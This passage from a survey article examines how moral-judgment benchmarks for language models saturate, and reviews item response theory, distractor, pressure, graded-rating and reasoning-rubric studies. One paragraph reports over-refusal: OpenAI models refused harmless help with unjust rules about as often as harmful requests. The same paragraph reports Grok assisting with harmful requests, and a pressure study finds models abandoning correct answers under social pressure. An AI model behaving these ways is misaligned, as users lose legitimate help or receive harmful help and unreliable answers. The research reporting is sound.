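Models with nearly equal scores can be good at different things. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning items. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Part of the variation came from answer preferences rather than reasoning, as some models did better when the correct answer was "Yes" and others when it was "No". Two models had finished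 14 correct answers apart, and removing the estimated effect of these preferences moved them hundreds of ranks in opposite directions. Moral items often ask for "yes" or "no", or "wrong" or "not wrong", so a preference for one of these words could easily be mistaken for moral ability.

Some useful measures aren't meant to have a single dimension. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five separate signs, such as pulse and skin colour, which aren't expected to predict one another perfectly. Moral competence could be similar. If so, a poor fit to the curve would not mean that the test was bad, but a single difficulty value for each item would be misleading.

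### Applying the method to machine-written moral items

The audits above provide little evidence about machine-written moral items with right answers. Desai and colleagues dropped the easy half of MoralChoice before their item-level analysis, and the other audits included no moral benchmark. Takayama and Shimizu cite a 2026 paper by Ebara and colleagues that used item response theory to validate a set of questions on medical ethics.

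Among the tests already described, the closest to this kind of analysis is Sam and Vavekanand's regression for MedLaw. It gave every item its own difficulty and every model its own ability level, so it is in effect a one-parameter item response model. The difficulties had a standard deviation of about 2.5 log-odds units. If they are normally distributed, the hardest sixth of the items supplies about half of the test's information about GPT-4, the highest-scoring model, and the easier half supplies about 6%.

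Only a small part of MedLaw was therefore useful for comparing strong models. The law students who checked a sample of its items doubted many of the labels. If the doubtful labels are mostly on items that models miss, which seems likely, the items that separate the best models also have the least reliable labels. Five models are too few to check this from their answers alone.

Better tables of item-level results are becoming available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish results for every item in a standard format. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* is a public table covering 77 older open models and 895 human-written moral items.

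Most of those 77 models score near 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and the best scores 63.1%. The test therefore has a floor effect rather than a ceiling effect, at least for these models. In the table's item-level data, only about 4% of the models got one particular item right, including Pythia-70M, one of the smallest. Random guessing would produce far more correct answers, so most models must have agreed on a different option. A person would have to read the item to find out whether its label is wrong or it misleads better models.

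A researcher could do the same for the low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice with answers from a few dozen models. The simplest step is to count the items that every model gets right. The researcher could then fit the one-parameter curve to the remaining items, with a 50% floor for guessing, and add up their information at the strongest model's level. The total would show how large a difference in ability the test can still detect. Giving the same models human-written items from ETHICS would put both sets of difficulties on one scale. This would show whether the machine-written items are easier and by how much, though it would not be a controlled experiment on authorship because the tasks differ.

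A researcher could use the same table to test whether models do better on labels from a related model. The test would check whether OpenAI's models match GPT-4's labels more often than the curve predicts for their overall ability. Exam designers use this kind of check, called differential item functioning analysis, to find questions that favour one group over another of equal ability. Only seven of the 53 models in Desai's set come from OpenAI, so the test would detect only a large advantage.

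Probabilities could add some detail that right and wrong answers lack. Two models may both choose to wait for the pedestrian, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 99.9%. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with only right or wrong answers. Those simulations assumed that the two kinds of record measure the same ability, but in real MMLU records for 22 models, they gave systematically different ability estimates. Models that reason before they answer also don't provide a simple probability for each option. And a model that gives waiting a probability of 95% may be less sure of the answer format, rather than more willing to hit the pedestrian.

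## Tests with harder or altered moral items

If two models score the same on easy items but differently on harder or altered ones, the tie was probably due to the test. Several experiments have found such differences, though some of the differences have little to do with moral judgment.

### Irrelevant stories before MoralChoice items

The most direct evidence comes from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, because it altered the low-ambiguity items that GPT-4 wrote for MoralChoice. In one of these scenarios, you decide whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers put an unrelated story before each scenario and joined the two with the word "Later". They took the stories from a database of short texts that people had rated for pleasantness. In a pleasant story, you wake up rested and make breakfast. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after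 a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station.

There were ten stories of each kind, and the researchers paired every story with every scenario. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the action that follows the moral rule.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
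| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Gap between best and worst | 3.6 points | 25.0 points | 23.9 points | 32.2 points |

The four models score almost equally well without a story. When an unpleasant story is added, the gap between the best and worst models grows ninefold, and Qwen falls from just ahead of Gemma to nearly ten points behind it.

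The paper's headline result, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama alone. Neutral stories produced two-thirds of Llama's drop, so a small model may simply answer less reliably after a long preamble. The difference between neutral and unpleasant stories is a better measure of the effect of emotion. It was 12.7 points for Qwen, 9.2 for Llama, 2.1 for Gemma and 0.9 for GPT-4.1.

Unpleasant stories lowered GPT-4.1's score by only one point and Qwen's by 12, but GPT-4.1 had the least room to show an effect. Its probability of choosing the worse action rose about sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%. In log-odds, which undo the compression near 100%, the stories moved GPT-4.1 by 1.9 and Qwen by 2.1. These figures are averages over all the items, so a handful of items could account for GPT-4.1's whole change.

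Some of the lower scores may not reflect bad moral judgment. The question was "Which of the following would you do?", and when Qwen could reason before answering, its reasoning addressed what a person was likely to do after such an experience. Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama.

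Kilov and colleagues first asked six models and a group of lay people to explain the moral issues in 12 published vignettes. Other people compared the written answers in pairs, without a list of correct answers. The models did as well as the lay people or better on every measure. The researchers then used 12 new vignettes, in which GPT-4o had removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three models were significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating a lay answer on this measure fell from 53% to 41%.

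That is a clear reversal, but the judges and the lay answers had changed along with the vignettes. Professional philosophers also did not beat lay people in the second experiment. Either the philosophers had no advantage on these cases, or the judges couldn't recognise it.

### Small changes that should change the answer

A good judge should ignore irrelevant details and notice relevant ones. For some of their edits, van Nuenen and Sachdeva told a model to change one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, so any change of verdict counted as instability. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, instead took 30 scenarios from published psychology experiments and changed a few words, or even one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot.

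Researchers asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the changed items on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR rated both versions. CENTAUR is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments.

| Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
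|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon → running the course to win it | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |

The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the changed ones. People moved their ratings by 2.2 points on average, compared with about 1.2 for CENTAUR and Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini.

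Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similarity of wording more than to similarity of meaning. That fits GPT-4o-mini's rating of the marathon runner, which was as bad as its rating of the cheat. But the near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios were not strong evidence that the models make fine moral distinctions, because those scenarios also have a ceiling effect. People's average ratings were all below −1.9 or above 2.3. Someone who gave every good deed one rating and every bad deed another would correlate with people's averages at 0.99, at least as high as any of the models.

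Some of the changed scenarios are bizarre, such as one in which a man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. People also disagreed more about the changed scenarios, with the typical spread of ratings on a single scenario rising from 1.6 points to 2.2. Thirty scenarios are too few to show which of the four models did best.

### Pressure to change an answer

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) added pressure to items by telling nine models that experts or a majority of people favoured a particular answer, without giving reasons. The favoured answer was sometimes the labelled one and sometimes the other. They used 2,000 items from the human-written ETHICS dataset and 1,000 factual questions, all with two options.

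Under the strongest pressure, the models gave up 37.1% of their correct moral answers and corrected 36.8% of their wrong ones. On factual questions, they gave up 31.8% of correct answers and corrected 40.2% of wrong ones. Kim and Flanigan call the moral pattern "direction-blind" because the models followed pressure toward wrong answers about as often as pressure toward right ones.

The models' moral scores before any pressure suggest a simpler explanation, that their answers were close to random. The scores averaged 50.3%, with a range of 47.9% to 53.4%, and guessing would give 50%. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the ones marked correct are a random half of its answers, so pressure should change them as often as it changes the rest, whatever the model understands about morality. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, while GPT-5 scored 67.4% on ETHICS items in the separate test described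 earlier, so the conversion of the items may partly explain the low scores. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models abandon moral answers that they reliably get right.

The experiment separated models with nearly equal scores. Llama 3.1 70B changed 10.4% of its correct moral answers, and GPT-4o-mini changed 68.2%. But a low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, since a model that always chose the same letter would never change an answer. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, changed only 11.5%, a smaller share than GPT-4o. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it changed 90.7%.

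Pressuring models is more informative on items they already answer well. Li and colleagues' persuasive arguments and MedLaw's adversarial role prompts both revealed differences between models that had scored above 90%.

### Contested scenarios

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared five models released by April 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) with and without extra reasoning. A single independent researcher wrote the 100 scenarios, drawing on moral philosophy and current policy debates. The scenarios have no labels, and no ethicists checked them. The researcher measured agreement among the models rather than their accuracy.

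In instant mode, with reasoning off or minimal, the five models agreed perfectly on 79 "easy" scenarios (a Krippendorff's alpha of 1.00), but their agreement was close to chance on 21 "hard" ones (0.08). The paper acknowledges that the 1.00 was guaranteed, because the researcher sorted the scenarios after seeing the answers and defined the easy ones as those on which all five models agreed.

The alpha of 0.08 is also partly guaranteed, because every hard scenario had at least one dissenting model. That meant at most six of the ten pairs of models could agree on any scenario. If the verdicts were split about evenly overall, alpha couldn't be much above 0.2. On average, 5.4 pairs agreed, so about 15 of the 21 scenarios had only one dissenter. The models were therefore less divided than "near chance" suggests.

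With reasoning turned on, the average number of agreeing pairs on the hard scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. On the easy scenarios, alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.95 because one model disagreed with the others on each of four scenarios. Chance variation would produce the same pattern, because scenarios chosen for agreement or disagreement in one run tend to show less of it in the next. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

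The hard scenarios are mostly ones that people argue about, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, or editing human embryos. The models agreed on familiar cases like the standard trolley problem, where all five models would pull the lever, killing one person to save five. The paper warns that the models may have memorised the usual answer. The harder scenarios did reveal differences between the models, but without agreed answers, nobody can say which model was better.

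### Graded ratings

A choice between two options doesn't show how strongly a model favours one of them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) instead has the model rate how acceptable an action is, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, and separately rate the alternative. Huang converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the alternative's rating from the action's to get the model's "stance", which runs from −1 to 1.

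Huang repeated this in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording, for 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, depending on the model. Yes-no questions were much less reliable. A consistent model should reverse its answer when asked whether it opposes an action instead of whether it approves of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, where the largest possible bias is 1 in either direction, mostly because it avoided the word "yes". GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased, at −0.08, but it strongly preferred the affirmative verdict (0.42) when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

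A graded scale can also explain why some biases disappear on clear-cut items. Huang models the chance of choosing an action as

chance of choosing the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−(stance ± m)/s))

where m is how far the framing of the question pushes the model and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.1. If the stance is 0.05, the two framings give chances of 82% and 38%, a gap of 44 points. If the stance is 0.8, they give 99.99% and 99.9%. The model is just as easy to push in both cases, but on the clear item the push doesn't show. A model that gives stable answers to easy moral items may therefore still be very sensitive to framing.

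Ratings can also reach the end of their scale. In Schröder and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini gave the lowest possible rating, −4, in all ten runs to executing surrendering soldiers, shaking a baby until it nearly died, and eating a pizza off a dead body. Huang avoids this problem by using dilemmas, but these have no right answer, so a model's stance shows only which way it leans.

Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text and used other models to sort the answers. Two families of sorting models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The free-text results correlated with the graded ratings at a median of 0.87, so the ratings seem to measure something stable about the models.

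### Judging the written solution

Two models can choose the same answer for very different reasons. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether those differences still show which model is more capable once every strong model gets an item right.

The researchers recreated saturation using older models. They called an item saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. Another language model then compared pairs of correct solutions to these items. The researchers used earlier models of known ability to convert the comparisons into a prediction of how newer models would do on harder items.

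For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, or a typical error of about half a unit of ability. Guessing that every new model was as good as the average earlier one gave an average squared error 5.3 times as large. Comparing solutions in pairs was essential, since scoring each solution separately, or using features such as its length, didn't do significantly better than this guess. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge at least tripled the error in science, coding and cybersecurity.

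The method can also fail badly when models change. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, released in early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the simple guess in four of the ten half-year periods tested.

The experiment didn't include moral items, and the method would be difficult to apply to them. A MoralChoice answer can be a single letter, so models would have to explain their answers to give a judge something to compare. Turning the comparisons into ability estimates also required harder items with reliable answers, which moral testing lacks. A language model judge might also prefer moral arguments that resemble its own. People could compare the explanations instead, as they did for Kilov and colleagues, but the philosophers' results in that study are a reason for caution.

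### Writing items to a target difficulty

Developers could also try to write moral items at the right difficulty. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, built a system called GETA to do this. They started with 15,000 existing items about bias, ethics and toxic language, and estimated their difficulty and discrimination from the answers of eight models. They then trained Llama 3 8B to write new items for a given difficulty and discrimination.

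In each round, GETA estimates a model's ability and writes 100 new items aimed at that level. All eight models answer them, which gives each item a measured difficulty. GETA keeps the ten items closest to the target difficulty and retrains the item writer on those that missed it by a wide margin. Unlike adaptive selection from a fixed bank, this method doesn't run out of hard items.

On the ethics items, GETA separated models that scored almost the same on a fixed test. Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 2 70B and Orca 2 13B scored 0.55, 0.53 and 0.52 on the fixed test, and 0.30, 0.14 and 0.45 with GETA. However, adaptive selection from the existing items gave 0.25, 0.22 and 0.42, so most of the separation came from matching items to the models, and writing new items added little. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the item writer with a fixed bank, the average correlation with other measures of the models'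 values fell only from 0.875 to 0.859. They also rescaled every set of scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1, so readers can't tell how close the best model was to a ceiling.

The new items are a bigger concern. In one, a boy doesn't feel like going to a dance after his mother left, so he stays home, and the model must name the virtue or vice this shows. GPT-3.5 answered "introversion", which is neither. In another, a lady doesn't mind that a boy is shirtless and tells him he looks handsome. GPT-3.5 gave four different answers in four attempts, including "neutral". The system rated this item harder (1.28) than one about a masked man who didn't care whom he killed (1.01). The item about the lady probably is harder to answer, because it has no clear moral content. A system that measures difficulty only by how models answer can't distinguish a demanding moral question from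 a badly written one.

### Hard items that don't test moral judgment

The Moral Scenarios questions in MMLU show that a moral test can be hard because of its format rather than its moral content. The developers kept only scenarios on which at least four out of five people agreed, such as wearing a fake moustache to a costume party. But each question pairs two scenarios and has four combinations of answers to choose from, and many models in 2023 did little better than guessing.

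Those models did much better when they judged one scenario at a time. The need to judge two scenarios correctly explains only part of the gap. A model that judges about 85% of single scenarios correctly should get both right about 72% of the time if its mistakes are independent. Most of the difficulty came from the lettered options. When short statements replaced them, GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well as it had on single scenarios, even though each question still contained two scenarios.

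The format also changed how models compared. Llama 2 70B did poorly on the paired questions but did slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on single scenarios. Several models with 13 billion parameters had very different scores on the paired questions but similar ones on single scenarios. The gaps on the paired questions came from the test, and the similar scores on single scenarios probably described the models' moral judgment better.

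Developers can also make items harder by making them more controversial. *MoReBench* (2025) prompted a model to rewrite dilemmas so that they were "very difficult to decide". *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) asked three models to write dilemmas and "avoid an obviously correct answer", then kept 60 of the 600. *Me, Myself, and π* defined controversy as disagreement between model judges. Controversial items work well for studying how models change their minds or describe their own choices, because these studies don't require a right answer. They don't work for an agreement score, because the label would only record which side its author took.

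The remaining shortcut is to keep only the items that strong models get wrong. But strong models rarely fail clear items, so wrong labels account for many of their apparent failures, and that share rises as the models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a model makes a mistake on 1% of items whatever the label. It will disagree with about 10 of the 980 correct labels and nearly all 20 of the wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the items in a "hard" test made from these disagreements would have wrong labels. For a model that makes mistakes on 10% of items, the share would be about 16%.

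The most useful items would be obvious to people and hard for models. The marathon item comes close, since there is nothing wrong with running a race to win it and GPT-4o-mini rated this at −3.9. But people's ratings of that item varied widely, perhaps because some suspected a trick or misread the sentence, so developers would still have to check which of these items people agree on. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. The strongest current models may rate such items correctly, and their scores would then bunch near the maximum again.

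## What a near-perfect score shows about moral competence

Suppose a model matches the label on all 687 low-ambiguity items in MoralChoice. Its true error rate on items like these may not be zero, but it can't be high. A model with a true rate of 1% would get through 687 independent items without a mistake only about one time in a thousand. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate r at which a flawless run would happen one time in twenty:

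(1 − r)^687 = 0.05

If a model makes no mistakes on 687 items, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 0.44%, or one mistake in 230 items. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same bound for any long test without mistakes. One mistake on the 687 items raises the bound to 0.69%, and seven mistakes (a score of 99.0%) raise it to 1.9%.

An error rate of 0.44% may still be too high for a product with millions of users, since a million such choices would include more than 4,000 mistakes. A developer who wanted to show a rate below 0.01% would need about 30,000 items without a mistake.

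The bound also applies only to items drawn in the same way, which here means scenarios that GPT-4 writes from Gert's rules and that annotators find obvious. It doesn't cover the ambiguous scenarios that the annotators removed. And it limits only the average error rate over all items. If the items are spread evenly over the ten rules, each rule has about 69, and a flawless run on those shows only that the error rate for that rule is below about 4.2%.

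Within these limits, a near-perfect score is good evidence that a model has no major defect. A flaw that affects 1% of such items would almost certainly appear at least once in 687 items, but one that affects 0.1% would have only about a 50% chance of appearing.

A saturated test is also useful for detecting when a model gets worse. If retraining takes a model from 99.5% to 97.5%, the drop is three standard errors on 687 items, whereas a drop from 75% to 73% is less than one. This comparison overstates the test's sensitivity, because the first drop is about sixteen times as large as the second in log-odds. A model therefore has to get much worse before the test detects the change.

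### When tied models count as equal

Two models that tie near the maximum need not be equally good. If each makes seven mistakes on 687 items, the 90% confidence interval for the gap between them is about ±0.9 percentage points, so one model's true error rate could be more than twice the other's. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the models are equal either, because a small or easy test can fail to detect even a large difference.

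Researchers who want to show that two models perform about equally well can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that model A leads by the margin or more and one to rule out the same for model B. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the gap is probably smaller than the margin. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. They have to choose the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick one wide enough for the tests to succeed.

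Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used this method outside morality. Forty-seven people rated how closely ten models' answers to 62 open questions matched answers written by experts. Eight of the models deviated from the experts' answers by 78–81%, and an ordinary significance test found no difference among them. The researchers then ran equivalence tests on all 28 pairs of these eight models. Every pair was equivalent within five points, and 24 were equivalent within three. The other four were among the pairs furthest apart, such as Llama and DeepSeek, whose gap of 2.9 points left almost no room for noise. The researchers call this cluster a ceiling, but its scores were poor, with average ratings below 2 out of 5.

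An equivalence margin in percentage points is much less informative near a real ceiling. The two models from the earlier example score 99.3% and 98.2% on easy items. On 687 items, the 90% interval for their gap runs from about 0.2 to 2.1 points, so they would count as equivalent under a three-point margin. But the better model's ability is one unit higher, enough to give it a 23-point lead on hard items.

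Equivalence is harder to show when the margin is a ratio of error rates. If two models both have a true error rate of 1%, a researcher would need about 10,400 items to have an 80% chance of showing that neither makes more than 1.5 times as many mistakes as the other. Sampling noise alone can reverse the order of the leading models, so failing to show that they are equal doesn't justify ranking them by score.

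### Right verdicts and competence

The distinction between giving the right answer and being competent comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky separated competence, speakers' knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it. Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, Joshua May and others applied the distinction to morality in a roadmap that *Nature* published in 2026. May and his co-authors argue that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", as quoted in UAB Reporter. A test covers a few hundred cases, but a deployed model has to handle far more, including some that nobody thought to test. Good answers on the test justify trusting the model in those cases only if they come from an ability that also works there.

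*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three difficulties that the roadmap identifies, and all three apply to easy two-option items. One is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Almost any collection of human writing condemns running people over, so a correct answer about the driver and the pedestrian doesn't show whether the model reasoned or reproduced a pattern.

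Moral questions are also multidimensional. Their answers depend on many interacting considerations, while other considerations only look relevant. In a low-ambiguity item, one consideration usually decides the answer. The last difficulty is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, depending on how someone asks. Low-ambiguity items don't reveal this, because nearly every standpoint gives the same answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* adds that a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

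A model could score 100% on MoralChoice without moral competence by blindly siding with the rule, since the labelled action always keeps one of Gert's rules. Some models do lean that way. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused these requests nearly as often as the control requests, which they were right to refuse. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two better. Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many obviously harmful requests.

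Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by what people expect of a reasonable person. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. A near-perfect agreement score is evidence that a model's verdicts are acceptable, at least in clear cases. It provides little evidence of consistency unless the test repeats its items in altered forms, and no evidence about the model's reasons. About half of the 69 papers in their survey had models justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the justifications produced the verdicts.

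Lazar, a philosopher who co-wrote that survey, draws two further distinctions. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and practical competence is acting on them. A person can have either without the other. Local competence is reasoning well about one case, and global competence is making judgments that fit together across many. A score on separate two-option questions is mostly evidence of local, analytical competence.

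One of Lazar's experiments shows how far local competence can exceed global competence. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each a series of seven statements that differ only in the amount of whatever makes the outcome worth choosing. The models put the statements within a ladder in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared every statement with 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model should prefer a statement more often the higher it stands on its ladder. The best models met this standard in only 70–80% of cases, and an untuned base model in 10%. (Lazar calls these figures the share of violations, but that would make the base model the most coherent, so they must be the share without violations.) The statements were fairly arbitrary and were not moral dilemmas, so the result is only suggestive for moral tests.

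### The dispute over moral reasoning

*MoReBench* grades a model's reasoning directly. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 per dilemma. A criterion might require an analysis to mention a particular person's interests, or to avoid recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model checks which ones the tested model's reasoning meets.

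On average, the models met 77.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% of those for logical reasoning, which concern how the analysis combines competing considerations. In one dilemma, coaches worried that an AI chess tutor might weaken students' critical thinking. GPT-5-mini connected this to the risk that the students would do worse in their next tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The two averages come from the paper's text. Its table gives 81.1% and 47.9%, which match the averages of the 14 models listed there, but the gap is over 30 points in both cases.

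The harm criteria are the closest *MoReBench* comes to easy two-option items, so the gap suggests that models can reliably reject bad options and still reason poorly about hard choices. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A criterion with a negative weight counts as met when the fault is absent, so a model can meet it by leaving the subject out. If many harm criteria work this way, they are easier to meet for reasons unrelated to moral skill.

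*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which Lazar co-wrote with Menghang Zhu, disputes the pessimistic reading. They first argue that the models and philosophers had different tasks. The philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models wrote an analysis. When the models wrote lists too, even small models such as Mistral 7B captured 81–86% of the philosophers' points, although their free-form analyses scored only 53–58%.

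Their second point is that wording affects scores. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria that made much the same moral point, and scored the same response against both criteria in each pair. The responses met the human criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. Many of the human criteria combined several demands, or added words like "honestly" that made them harder to meet. *MoReBench* had told its writers to avoid criteria tied to one line of argument, and by that rule 44% of the human criteria needed rewriting. After the rewriting, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

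This shows that a score of 70 on the original criteria didn't mean that a model had missed 30% of what matters, but it doesn't show that 89 is the right figure. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both models were scored on the new criteria. Making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet, even when the original demand was reasonable. Two weak models each met more than four-fifths of the rewritten criteria with positive weights.

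The rewriting also pushed a difficult test towards a ceiling. The gap between the best and worst model narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6. Measured in log-odds, with the scores treated as proportions, the gap grew slightly, from about 0.56 to 0.75. The narrower gap in points is therefore probably the usual compression near the top of a scale, rather than a sign that the models had become more alike.

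Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that small models already have the moral knowledge, but a list of sensible general points, such as the need to consider everyone affected, might match many criteria for almost any dilemma. Scoring a model's list for one dilemma against the human criteria for another would show how much of the match comes from such general points.

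Both papers would be easier to judge with a human score for comparison. Zhu and Lazar write that without one, nobody can tell whether 60% is better or worse than a person would do. *MoReBench* does include something close to one. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts tried to write good analyses of about 500 words, which scored 0.53 on average. Another group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55. The printed formula runs from −1 to 1, which would put these experts at about 77% of the weighted criteria, but the accompanying text describes a scale from 0 to 100, which would put them at about 54%. On either reading, careful human experts fell well short of full marks, so a model's score of 70 doesn't show incompetence.

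The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Models seem able to list most of the relevant considerations when asked, but often leave some out when they write an analysis. Which of these matters more depends on how the model is used. Someone asking for advice, for example, usually gets an analysis. Zhu and Lazar also limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and say that their results don't settle whether the models judge for the right reasons.

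### Cases that nobody has tidied up

The dilemmas in both papers include only what the writer considered relevant. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that the people who write such cases do 99% of the work and then test the model on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but Kilov and colleagues describe what the work involves. The writer keeps only the details that matter, leaves out distractions like the weather, uses loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with an explicit choice. Readers also assume that a short text mentions things for a reason. The option to "accelerate and hit the pedestrian" is an example of a choice prepared in this way.

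Their comparison of published and newly written vignettes tested whether this help matters. Three models did worse than lay people on the new vignettes. All three were worse at spotting the relevant features, and two were also worse at weighing them, but no model was significantly worse at attaching reasons to the features or reaching a conclusion. Whoever writes a tidy two-option item has already done the spotting and weighing for the model. The experiment was small, so it gives a reason to test these early steps separately but can't show precisely how weak the models are.

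The later study by largely the same group, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 short cases, and eight models listed the morally relevant features of each. The researchers then repeated the exercise with an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or a previous chat on another subject as a distraction. The distractions changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

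The researchers compared each model's two lists using a measure of similarity in meaning, because this needs no correct answers and no model as judge. But a model that gave the same vague list both times would also pass. The researchers rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on the plain versions, so they assume high scores there rather than measuring them. Lazar writes that spotting moral features in short texts "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may not be able to tell good models apart. The test is still somewhat demanding, since the distractions badly confused a very small model with half a billion parameters.

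### Reconstructing moral arguments

Another way to test reasoning is to check whether a model can work out what follows from a moral principle. *Position* (2026), the position paper behind one such test, argues that researchers have mostly measured whether models share human moral priorities and neglected whether models can tell what those priorities require in practice.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on moral theory and asked twelve leading models to supply the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. F1 here combines the share of a model's claims that were correct with the share of the expected claims that it found.

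The instructions contributed a lot to the low scores. Models asked to list every possible conclusion lost points for listing too many, and a model that split one expected claim into two correct halves could get no credit from the judge. In a second round with five newer models, telling them how many premises to supply raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.51 to 0.66 on questions that asked for premises. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but these scores are inflated because the researchers chose the best instructions after seeing the results. With the same instructions for every model, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09.

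The researchers also removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions about conclusions. The scores barely fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose. Kierans and colleagues think the models already knew these famous arguments and completed them from memory. This is an example of the facsimile problem, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could reason from an unfamiliar principle.

The test has no human baseline, a single annotator approved the expected answers, and the judge agreed only moderately with a person. Its results therefore can't establish how well models reason, which illustrates how a low score can be as hard to interpret as a high one.

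### The case for easy tests

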